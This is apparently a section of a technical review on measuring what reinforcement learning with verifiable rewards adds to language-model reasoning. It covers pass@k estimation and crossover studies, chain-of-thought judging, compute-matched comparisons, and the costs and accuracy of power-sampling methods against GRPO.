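An experimenter doesn't know $p_i$. Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any of them is right gives a noisy estimate, because each problem can only score 0 or 1. The standard method draws a larger number of answers, n, counts the c correct ones, and computes

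$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k answers from the n, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$. Substituting the observed rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 0.67, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average. For k = 1, the estimator reduces to $c/n$.

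If n is smaller than k, there is no group of k answers to choose, and if n equals k, there is only one, so the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1. For this reason, n should be well above k. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each of their curves, which makes the right-hand end the noisiest part, even though their argument depends on it most. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one lucky answer among the 1,024 sampled for a problem can move the score at that end by 3.3 points.

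### How the curves can cross

A base model might solve each of two problems with probability 0.3, while an RL model solves the first with probability 0.95 and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.499 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The RL model is better for someone who gets only one answer, while the base model is better if they get eight and can tell which one is right.

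At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts. In 256 attempts, the model has a 0.92 probability of solving it at least once. If training lowers the success rate to one in 10,000, pass@1 barely changes, but that probability drops to 0.025.

Ideal KL-regularized training would raise the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem, so the pass@k curves would never cross. If they do cross, training must have lowered success on some problems. This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a reweighting of solution strategies that many problems share. Its main theorem is that once strategies have specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must lower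 success on some problem, and the curves cross when success also falls on the hardest problems. Experiments are needed to show how closely real training follows this model.

### What Yue and colleagues found

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with RL versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems. They added two RL models that do especially well on AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested two pairs of coding models and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that they trained on geometry problems. The starting models in the coding and vision tests had already been through instruction training or distillation.

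Both models in a pair got the same prompt with no worked examples and sampled at temperature 0.6. The output cap was 16,384 tokens, or about 32,000 for the larger coding pair. The largest k was 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, which has many science questions.

The RL models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 and still lost their lead. On the same contest, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all among those 23.

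The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

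On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six RL algorithms at k = 256, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500, and three did so on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. The base model might still overtake those RL models at a larger k, but these results don't support the paper's broader claim that base models consistently outperform RL models as k grows.

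Less varied output explains part of the loss. When the RL model's temperature was raised until its answers were about as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

To check whether the base model had merely guessed, they also read every solution with a correct final answer to the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 problems (they set aside one unclear case), and the RL model to 4 of 6. These samples are tiny, but they show that the base model's late successes are not all luck.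 The coding results are stronger evidence, since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

### Prolonged training and a statistical retest

One reply is that earlier RL runs may have stayed within a single domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. The ProRL team, which developed a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, suspected this, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The team found new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

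Chen Yang retested the ProRL model along with other public RL models. To test whether two pass@k curves cross, Yang calculated a single confidence band for the difference between them across all values of k. Separate error bars at each k can't establish a crossing, because scores at neighboring values of k come from the same answers. Yang counted a crossing only if the band was entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one. The main test used 1,060 competition problems, 128 answers per problem and a cap of 32,768 tokens. All four RL models started from distilled models.

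| RL model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Prolonged training did not prevent a crossing, at least in the smaller model. But the loss at k = 128 is small compared with the gain at k = 1, and AceReason did not fall behind at any measured k. Wen and colleagues note that AceReason's developers had reported significant gains for k up to 1,024.

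Yang also reexamined the four SimpleRL-Zoo pairs that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. All four pairs of curves visibly crossed, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair met the statistical criterion, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of tests. The lack of significant results is weaker evidence against a crossing than it looks, because small losses are hard to detect. In simulations of one ProRL comparison with 1,000 problems and 256 answers each, the test detected a loss only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% took 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than sampling more answers per problem, so a 30-problem contest is poorly suited to detecting a crossing.

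The output cap can also determine whether the pass@k curves cross. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR and its starting model showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, a visible but unsupported one at 16,000, and a supported one at 32,000. At the lowest cap, 30.6% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, so the results missed problems that the starting model could solve with more tokens.

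Yang's study also compares results on individual problems. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none, much as in the two-problem example above. Hard problems became easier on average. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems solvable by the starting model on which the RL model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when given up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the RL model still failed to solve most of these problems.

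Yang then ran controlled training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sampled 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO fell below the base model's pass@k near k = 200 and stayed below it at larger k. A version trained to imitate written solutions had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k, consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding for distillation.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

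Wen and colleagues object to pass@k because it gives full credit to correct answers that a base model may have reached through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator but replaces c, the number of correct answers, with the number that are correct and also have sound chains of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before an answer. Reading so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one several times.

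They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B for K up to 1,024. Ordinary pass@K reproduced the pattern Yue and colleagues had described. With CoT-Pass@K, the RL model kept a clear lead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and the RL model showed no improvement on Minerva.

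Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of rollouts reason soundly. The average reward is then 0.41, and with large groups GRPO gives sound rollouts an average advantage of about +1.0 and unsound ones about −0.4. Training therefore favors sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. This result applies to problems in the training set, and it is compatible with the view that the base model could already produce the sound solutions.

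The experimental claim depends on whether the judge can detect bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by damaging 720 correct solutions in known ways. When they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer alone, Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 92% of the solutions, compared with 90% of the undamaged ones. Two larger judges were equally unable to detect the change. When only the final answer was changed, Wen and colleagues' judge still accepted 71%.

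The audit also found that CoT-Pass@k now adds little to pass@k. For Qwen2.5 models, which include the base model in the original experiment, CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points below pass@64. For newer small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, the difference was 4.1 points.

So CoT-Pass@K is weak evidence that RLVR extends what a model can solve. The judges reject many of the older models' solutions, and some of those may have serious flaws that changing a single number doesn't reproduce. But the judges may also be more likely to accept solutions written in an RL model's style, and the published scores can't separate the two explanations. Yue and colleagues' hand checks avoid this problem but cover only a few dozen solved problems.

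### How much of a pass@1 gain comes from new problems?

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) examines what a gain in pass@1 consists of. It compares 20 public RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models, using eight answers per problem in physics and mathematics. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning. The change in pass@1 splits exactly into three parts: finishing before the output cap, being right more often after finishing, and "reach". Reach is the RL model's score on problems where its starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the same quantity with the models swapped.

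Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Even this small gain may be partly due to chance, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.43. Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5% of the cases.

The sizes of the other two parts depended on the token cap. With 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing in time made up 82% of the change. For ProRL v2, tested on physics at the 8,000-token cap used in its training, finishing in time accounted for the whole gain. Where the starting models had enough tokens, most of the gain came from more reliable answers. Either kind of gain helps someone who wants one answer at that cap, but neither requires the RL model to solve problems the starting model couldn't.

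### Converting k to tokens

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, criticizes studies that report pass@k for an RL model while giving the base model only one or five attempts. It recommends using the same k for both. That removes one bias, but it equalizes compute only if each attempt uses the same amount.

With a total budget of $B$ FLOPs, the number of attempts a method can make is

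$$k = \frac{B}{\sum_m 2P_m N_m}$$

where the denominator is the cost of one answer, as before. For two models of the same size, this simplifies to $k = T/L$, the total number of tokens divided by the average length of an answer, including answers that hit the cap.

In the two-problem example, the curves crossed at k = 2. If the RL model's answers are three times as long as the base model's, one RL answer takes as many tokens as three base answers. At that budget the base model already leads, 0.66 to 0.475, and it stays ahead at every larger budget. If instead the base model's answers are four times as long, the RL model can make four attempts for each base attempt. It stays ahead until the budget allows eight RL attempts and two base attempts, when the base model leads by 0.51 to 0.50.

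On a plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the conversion shifts each curve horizontally by the logarithm of its answer length without changing its shape. The crossing moves to a smaller budget if training has lengthened the answers, as it did for R1-Zero, and to a larger one if training has shortened them. Distilled models often write long answers, so RL models that start from them may write shorter ones. A shared output cap limits the longest answers but doesn't make the average lengths equal.

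The number of models run per answer also affects which values of k to compare. A target steered by a guide of its own size uses twice the compute per answer, so its pass@16 should be compared with the unguided target's pass@32. If two 1.5-billion-parameter guides steer a 32-billion-parameter target, its pass@16 should be compared with about pass@17 for the unguided target.

*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) predicts that an RL model with $b$ samples will have the same pass rate as its base model with roughly $\alpha b^{\beta}$ samples, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted. If $\alpha$ were 4 and $\beta$ were 1, the base model would need four answers to match one RL answer. Those four answers would still take less compute if each were less than a quarter as long as the RL answer, but a checker would have to pick out the correct one.

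### Guessing

On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. With 16 guesses, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{16} = 0.99$$

A model that knows the answers to half the questions and always repeats the same wrong option on the rest has a pass@16 of 0.50, far below that of random guessing. Pass@k at large k is therefore almost meaningless on multiple-choice sets like GPQA Diamond.

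Open-ended answers make lucky guesses less likely but still possible. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. A language model doesn't guess uniformly, and it may do better if partial reasoning narrows the range. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their vision tests, and their AIME curves still crossed after they filtered out the guessable problems. But a base model's AIME score at k = 1,024 is hard to interpret unless someone has read the solutions.

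### The gap between coverage and selection

Pass@k measures coverage, which is whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A user also needs a way to identify the correct answer. Best-of-N accuracy equals pass@N if the checker is perfect; otherwise pass@N is an upper bound, and the accuracy of the answers the user receives may be far lower.

The base model in the two-problem example has a pass@8 of 0.94. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a vote over enough samples will return the right answer to both problems. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, the vote's accuracy will fall towards zero as the number of samples grows. Pass@8 is the same in both cases. The RL model would score 0.5 under voting with many samples, so which model is better depends on how the base model's errors are distributed, which pass@k does not measure.

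In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) report average accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and pass@32 from the same 32 answers, which makes this gap visible. Without an answer key, they trained models to imitate the reasoning they produced when shown a solution that agreed with the majority. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, pass@1 on AMC 2023 rose from 66.0% to 76.5% after training on the unlabeled test problems. They report that the model then solved problems it had never solved in 32 attempts. This is weak evidence of new ability, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time. They also report that its majority vote became more accurate on benchmarks where there was room to improve, which is more useful to someone without a checker. The gains were largest where the majority had been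 right by a narrow margin, and the method did harm where a large majority agreed on a wrong answer.

### Choosing a score

When a system returns one answer that nobody can check, pass@1 is the relevant score if the method samples once. If the method votes or ranks candidates, the relevant score is the accuracy of the answer it selects, and the comparison should give the RL model the same compute and selection method.

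For tasks with a reliable checker, such as programming problems with thorough tests, pass@k is the right score when k is a number of attempts the user has the compute to run and the results are plotted against tokens or FLOPs. A base model's lead at k = 1,024 doesn't matter to someone who will stop after ten attempts, and the RL model may have solved most of what it can within those ten.

Pass@k curves at large k are best suited to measuring which problems a base model can solve at all. They need many problems, answers that are hard to guess, a high limit on output length and some inspection of the reasoning. They also show whether a method has traded coverage for accuracy, which can happen with power sampling or a guide model as well as with reinforcement learning.

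## Can sampling from the base model alone match reinforcement learning?

Power sampling uses only the base model's own probabilities, with no guide model, learned scorer or answer key. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported that it came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming. Later tests mostly confirm that it improves on ordinary sampling. However, lowering the temperature achieves much of the same improvement without extra compute, while each power-sampled answer takes at least 12 times as many tokens as an ordinary one.

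### What the power distribution favors

For a prompt $x$ and a power $\alpha > 1$, the power distribution gives each complete answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the base model's distribution. At $\alpha = 4$, the value in most of the experiments, an answer that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

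A two-token example from Karan and Du puts numbers on the difference from low temperature. The base model gives the text *ab* a probability of 0.40, *ba* and *bb* 0.25 each, and *aa* zero. (These add up to 0.90, so the table rescales them.)

| First token | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 44% | 39% | 56% |
| b | 56% | 61% | 44% |

The base model gives b a slightly higher probability because two possible texts begin with it. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each token, which increases b's advantage. The power distribution instead squares the probability of each whole text, which makes b the less likely choice, since $0.40^2 = 0.16$ is more than $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$.

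Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a correction to low-temperature sampling:

$$\pi_\alpha(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha \, \zeta_t(y_t), \qquad \zeta_t(y_t) = \sum_{y_{>t}} p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})^\alpha$$

The factor $\zeta_t$ is large when a token leads to one dominant continuation and small when it leads to many unlikely ones. Token a has only one continuation, with probability 1, so its $\zeta$ is 1. Token b has two continuations, each with probability 0.5, so its $\zeta$ is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Multiplying the low-temperature odds of 39 to 61 by these factors gives 39 to 30.5, or the 56% and 44% in the last column.

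A second toy example, from Ji and colleagues, shows why this might help reasoning. A model asked for 2 + 2 makes a plan 40% of the time and then answers 4 with probability 0.95. Otherwise it guesses and answers 4 with probability 0.55. It is right 71% of the time at temperature 1, 74% at temperature 0.25, and 86% under the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$.

But suppose guessing always led to the same wrong answer. That answer would have a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.38 for the correct plan. The base model would be right 38% of the time, and the power distribution would be right only 14% of the time. Power sampling amplifies whatever the model is most likely to write, so it raises accuracy only when the most probable answers tend to be correct.

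### How the sampler builds an answer

Nobody can calculate the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method that needs only relative probabilities. They set $\alpha$ to 4 and divide the answer into blocks of 192 tokens, up to a cap of 3,072. Each block goes like this:

1. The model drafts the next 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the answer so far, including earlier blocks. The model keeps the text before that position and rewrites everything after it, up to the end of the current block, again at temperature 0.25.
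3. The sampler calculates an acceptance probability and uses it to choose at random between the new version and the old one.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model drafts the next block.

The acceptance probability for replacing the current text $y$ with the rewrite $y'$ is

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. This simplifies when the rewriting temperature is $1/\alpha$, as it is here. The model then proposes each token with probability $p^\alpha / Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $p^\alpha$ over the vocabulary. The powers cancel, leaving the product of the $Z$ values along the new text divided by the product along the old one.

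$Z$ is close to 1 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token, and small when it spreads probability over many. The sampler therefore always accepts a rewrite if the model's next-token probabilities were more concentrated overall, and sometimes accepts one if they were less concentrated. In the two-token example, it always accepts a change from *bb* to *ab*, but accepts the reverse change only half the time. With enough rewriting, this produces exactly the power distribution, but ten rounds per block don't guarantee that.

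### The cost of one answer

By the end of block $k$, the answer has $kB$ tokens, where $B$ is the block length, and a rewrite from a random position regenerates about half of them. With $N$ rewrites per block, an answer of $T$ tokens therefore requires

$$N \sum_{k=1}^{T/B} \frac{kB}{2} = \frac{NT}{4}\left(\frac{T}{B} + 1\right)$$

rewritten tokens. Karan and Du drop the "+1", which leaves a cost of $NT/4B$ times normal generation. Their answers on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, so they get $10 \times 679 / (4 \times 192) = 8.84$.

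Restoring the dropped term adds $N/4 = 2.5$, and including the first draft of each block, which the formula leaves out, adds 1, bringing the total to 12.34. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) derive the same full expression, $1 + N(T/B + 1)/4$, in *Power-SMC*. Even 12.34 is probably too low, because the number of rewritten tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, so a few long answers can raise the total far more than they raise the average length.

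The table below applies the formula to longer answers, still with blocks of 192 tokens and ten rewrites. The last column uses the earlier break-even formula for one GRPO pass through 7,500 problems with 16 rollouts each, assuming answers of equal length.

| Answer length (tokens) | Tokens generated | Multiple of a plain answer | Queries to break even with one GRPO pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 679 | 8,400 | 12.3 | 42,000 |
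| 3,072 | 134,000 | 43.5 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 million | 134 | 3,600 |
| 32,768 | 14 million | 430 | 1,100 |

Larger blocks would slow this growth, but each new block would add more text at once and need more rewriting. This sampler is hardly practical at the lengths that reasoning models often produce.

With no rewrites, the procedure is low-temperature sampling. On MATH500, the first two rewrites per block added 3 to 4 points for the Qwen models, and going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4. Two rewrites use about 3.3 times the compute of a plain answer. That is about a quarter of the compute ten rewrites use, for roughly half of the improvement over low-temperature sampling.

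Karan and Du remark that their power sampling method uses about as much compute as one epoch of GRPO (one pass through the training problems), if GRPO draws eight rollouts per problem and the training and test sets are the same size. They count only generated tokens, but when weight updates are included, eight rollouts use as much compute as 32 plain answers. Answering the test set once with power sampling therefore uses less compute than the GRPO epoch.

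By the third run through a test set of that size, however, the extra sampling has used more compute than the epoch. With the full MATH training set and 16 rollouts per problem, the extra sampling matches the training compute after about 85 runs through MATH500.

### How close do the scores come?

Karan and Du compared single answers from three models. The GRPO versions were trained only on problems from the MATH training set. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. All scores are percentages.

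| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
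| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling achieves 25.2 of GRPO's 28.9-point gain over the base model, a recovery rate of 87%. But low temperature alone raises the score to 69.0% at no extra cost. Measured from there, power sampling achieves 5.8 of the remaining 9.5 points, or 61%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two rates are 86% and 70%. The lower rates are the better measure of what the extra tokens buy, because anyone can change the temperature for free. (Qwen models may also have seen MATH500 problems during pretraining, which could make the correct answers unusually probable.)

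Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval for both Qwen models. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so HumanEval tests how well that training carries over to programming. The result is good evidence that power sampling works across subjects without retraining, but testing whether it can match reinforcement learning at programming would require comparing it with a model trained on programming problems.

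Power sampling's largest win over GRPO is with Phi on HumanEval, where it scores 73.2% and GRPO scores 13.4%. This is weak evidence for power sampling because GRPO lowered Phi's HumanEval score from 21.3%, and raised its MATH500 score by only 0.6 points even though the training problems were similar to those in MATH500. Low-temperature sampling also beats the GRPO model on HumanEval, by 45 points.

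Phi's baseline score depends heavily on the test setup. Azizi and colleagues measured 51.8% for ordinary sampling from the same model, 65.9% for low-temperature sampling and 62.8% for Metropolis–Hastings. In their setup, the repeated rewriting in Metropolis–Hastings produced slightly worse programs than sampling at low temperature.

The Metropolis–Hastings scores are also hard to reproduce exactly. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran the sampler on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight random seeds and got averages of 72.1% on MATH500, 55.1% on HumanEval and 33.9% on GPQA Diamond, all lower than the published single runs. If the low-temperature and GRPO scores stayed the same, the 61% recovery rate on MATH500 would fall to 33%. Those scores come from another setup and might change too, so the drop to 33% only roughly indicates how fragile the 61% figure is. On GPQA Diamond,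 the standard deviation between seeds was 4.1 points, which is too large to rank most of these methods from single runs.

Power sampling keeps more variety than GRPO. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Azizi and colleagues found that it solved about 98% of problems within 16 attempts, while GRPO leveled off near 90%. But they gave each method the same number of attempts, and by the token count above, 16 power-sampled answers use about as many tokens as 200 GRPO answers or 220 plain ones. In Karan and Du's test, ordinary sampling from the base model caught up with power sampling on pass@k at the largest k. At equal compute, ordinary sampling therefore probably solves at least as many problems as power sampling.

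### Faster samplers can use more compute

Ji and colleagues avoid rewriting by estimating the correction factor $\zeta_t$ directly. At each step, their sampler takes eight likely candidates for what comes next and generates eight continuations of each. It estimates $\zeta_t$ for each candidate by raising its continuations' probabilities to the power $\alpha - 1$ and averaging the results, then uses these estimates to choose between the candidates. Because each choice depends on a ratio of noisy estimates, the result is biased even though each estimate is right on average. A jackknife correction reduces this bias by recalculating the result with each continuation left out in turn.

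With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this method took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 for Metropolis–Hastings. The smallest speed-up was from 0.63 to 0.25 minutes, with DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA Diamond. The sampler still generates 64 continuations for each choice. It gains much of its speed by running them in parallel, so the time saved doesn't imply an equal saving in FLOPs.

Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, makes this trade more explicit. It uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a family of methods that maintain a population of weighted samples. The model writes 64 answers in parallel at temperature 0.25, and each answer's weight is the product of its $Z$ values so far. Every 64 tokens, the sampler checks whether a few answers hold most of the weight. If they do, it copies the high-weight answers, drops low-weight ones and resets the weights. At the end, it draws one answer with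 probability proportional to its final weight.

On MATH500, Power-SMC took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation, while Metropolis–Hastings took 16 to 28 times as long. Power-SMC is faster because it generates 64 answers in parallel, so its speed depends on spare capacity. Those 64 answers require 64 times the token computation of one, about five times what Metropolis–Hastings uses at 679 tokens.

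Guo and colleagues observe that a model is nearly certain of most tokens and that the uncertain ones occur in clusters, so their sampler doesn't rewrite blocks in which the model was never very uncertain. In other blocks, it starts its rewrites near the uncertain tokens and generates five alternatives at a time. One version rewrites only the current block, and another can go back through the whole answer.

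The largest advertised speed-up over Metropolis–Hastings, 12.6 times, is for HumanEval with a setting outside the recommended range. On MATH500, within that range, the speed-up was 3.5 to 3.8 times for the single-block version and only 1.1 to 1.2 times for the other. The single-block version generated about 25 to 27 tokens for every token in the final answer, and the other generated about 77 to 89. Both therefore use more compute than the formula gives for the sampler they are meant to speed up.

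The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The speed-ups come from different papers and hardware, so small differences between them mean little. Scores in the entropy-guided rows are averages over eight seeds at one of the recommended settings.

| Method | Score (%) | Tokens, relative to one answer | Speed-up over Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-temperature answer | 69.0 | 1 | 18 |
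| Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8 (72.1 over eight seeds) | 12.3 | 1 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 75.8 | 64 continuations per choice | 11 |
| Power-SMC | 76.1 | 64 | 12 |
| Entropy-guided, current block | 73.8 | 26 | 3.6 |
| Entropy-guided, whole answer | 74.4 | 84 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-32, ranked by probability | 68.4 | 32 | |
| Best-of-64, ranked by probability | 71.4 | 64 | |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 78.9 | 16 | |
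| One GRPO answer | 78.5 | about 1, plus training | |

A plain majority vote, which Ji and colleagues included as a baseline, scored highest with this model, beating all the power samplers and solving two more of the 500 problems than GRPO. It uses only about 30% more tokens than Metropolis–Hastings. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the vote scored 67.0% and Metropolis–Hastings 70.6%, so voting is not reliably better.

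### What about picking the most probable answer?

A simpler way to get answers that are probable under the base model is to draw N samples and keep the one with the highest likelihood under that model (best-of-N).

Power-SMC beat best-of-64 in all six comparisons that Azizi and colleagues ran with the two Qwen models, using 64 sequences per method. On MATH500 the margins were 4.5 and 4.7 points. But the baseline may have been weak. With Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, best-of-64 scored 65.9%, lower than the 72.0% for a single low-temperature answer.

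Their comparison with GRPO on the same test has a different problem. They report 78.1% for Power-SMC and 56.1% for GRPO, the same GRPO score that Karan and Du published. But they measured 64.0% for ordinary sampling from the untrained model, which is higher than the GRPO score and almost double the earlier figure of 32.9%. Either training on mathematics made the model worse at programming, or the GRPO score and the 64.0% come from different test setups. In both cases, the 22-point lead is not a good estimate of Power-SMC's advantage over reinforcement learning.

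Talwar and colleagues built a stronger version of the baseline, which they call best-of-N with resampling. It runs 16 low-temperature samples in parallel. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable partial answers and copies them to get back to 16. They also tested ordinary best-of-16, ranking answers by either total or average per-token log-probability. The scores are for MATH500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
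|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-16, total | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-16, average per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-16 with resampling | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the resampling version achieves 92% of Power-SMC's improvement over low-temperature sampling, and on Phi it achieves 80%. Ordinary best-of-16 achieves at most 55% on Qwen2.5-7B. So the claim that best-of-N recreates most of the gain holds for mathematics only if the search also drops weak answers along the way. This is consistent with an ablation by Azizi and colleagues, in which turning off resampling in Power-SMC lowered its score with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 76.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71.4% of best-of-64.

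On GPQA Diamond, Power-SMC beat low-temperature sampling by less than a point on two of the three models and did worse on the third. Best-of-16 with resampling did worse than low-temperature sampling on all three.

### Do the gains come from the power distribution?

Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers work by searching for probable text and never get close to the power distribution. With Power-SMC at $\alpha = 4$, 64 sequences were worth only about eight equally weighted ones within 64 tokens of a reset. By the end of one answer, the sequences traced back to six distinct beginnings. Changing $\alpha$ also barely affected the likelihoods of the final answers, which should rise with $\alpha$ under the true power distribution.

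Metropolis–Hastings has a similar weakness. At high $\alpha$, its decisions resembled those of a hill climber that accepts a rewrite whenever the text becomes more probable, and after 400 steps the chains had mostly stopped moving. The direct estimate of $\zeta_t$ also depends on a few continuations, because raising the probabilities of long continuations to a power magnifies the differences between them so much that the most probable one dominates the average.

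Whether a sampler converges matters for predicting what more compute would do, even if a user who wants correct answers may not care. If the gain came from better approximating the power distribution, more steps or more sequences should help. Talwar and colleagues tested this with Power-RLOO, a method that avoids the sampling problem by training models to match the power distribution.

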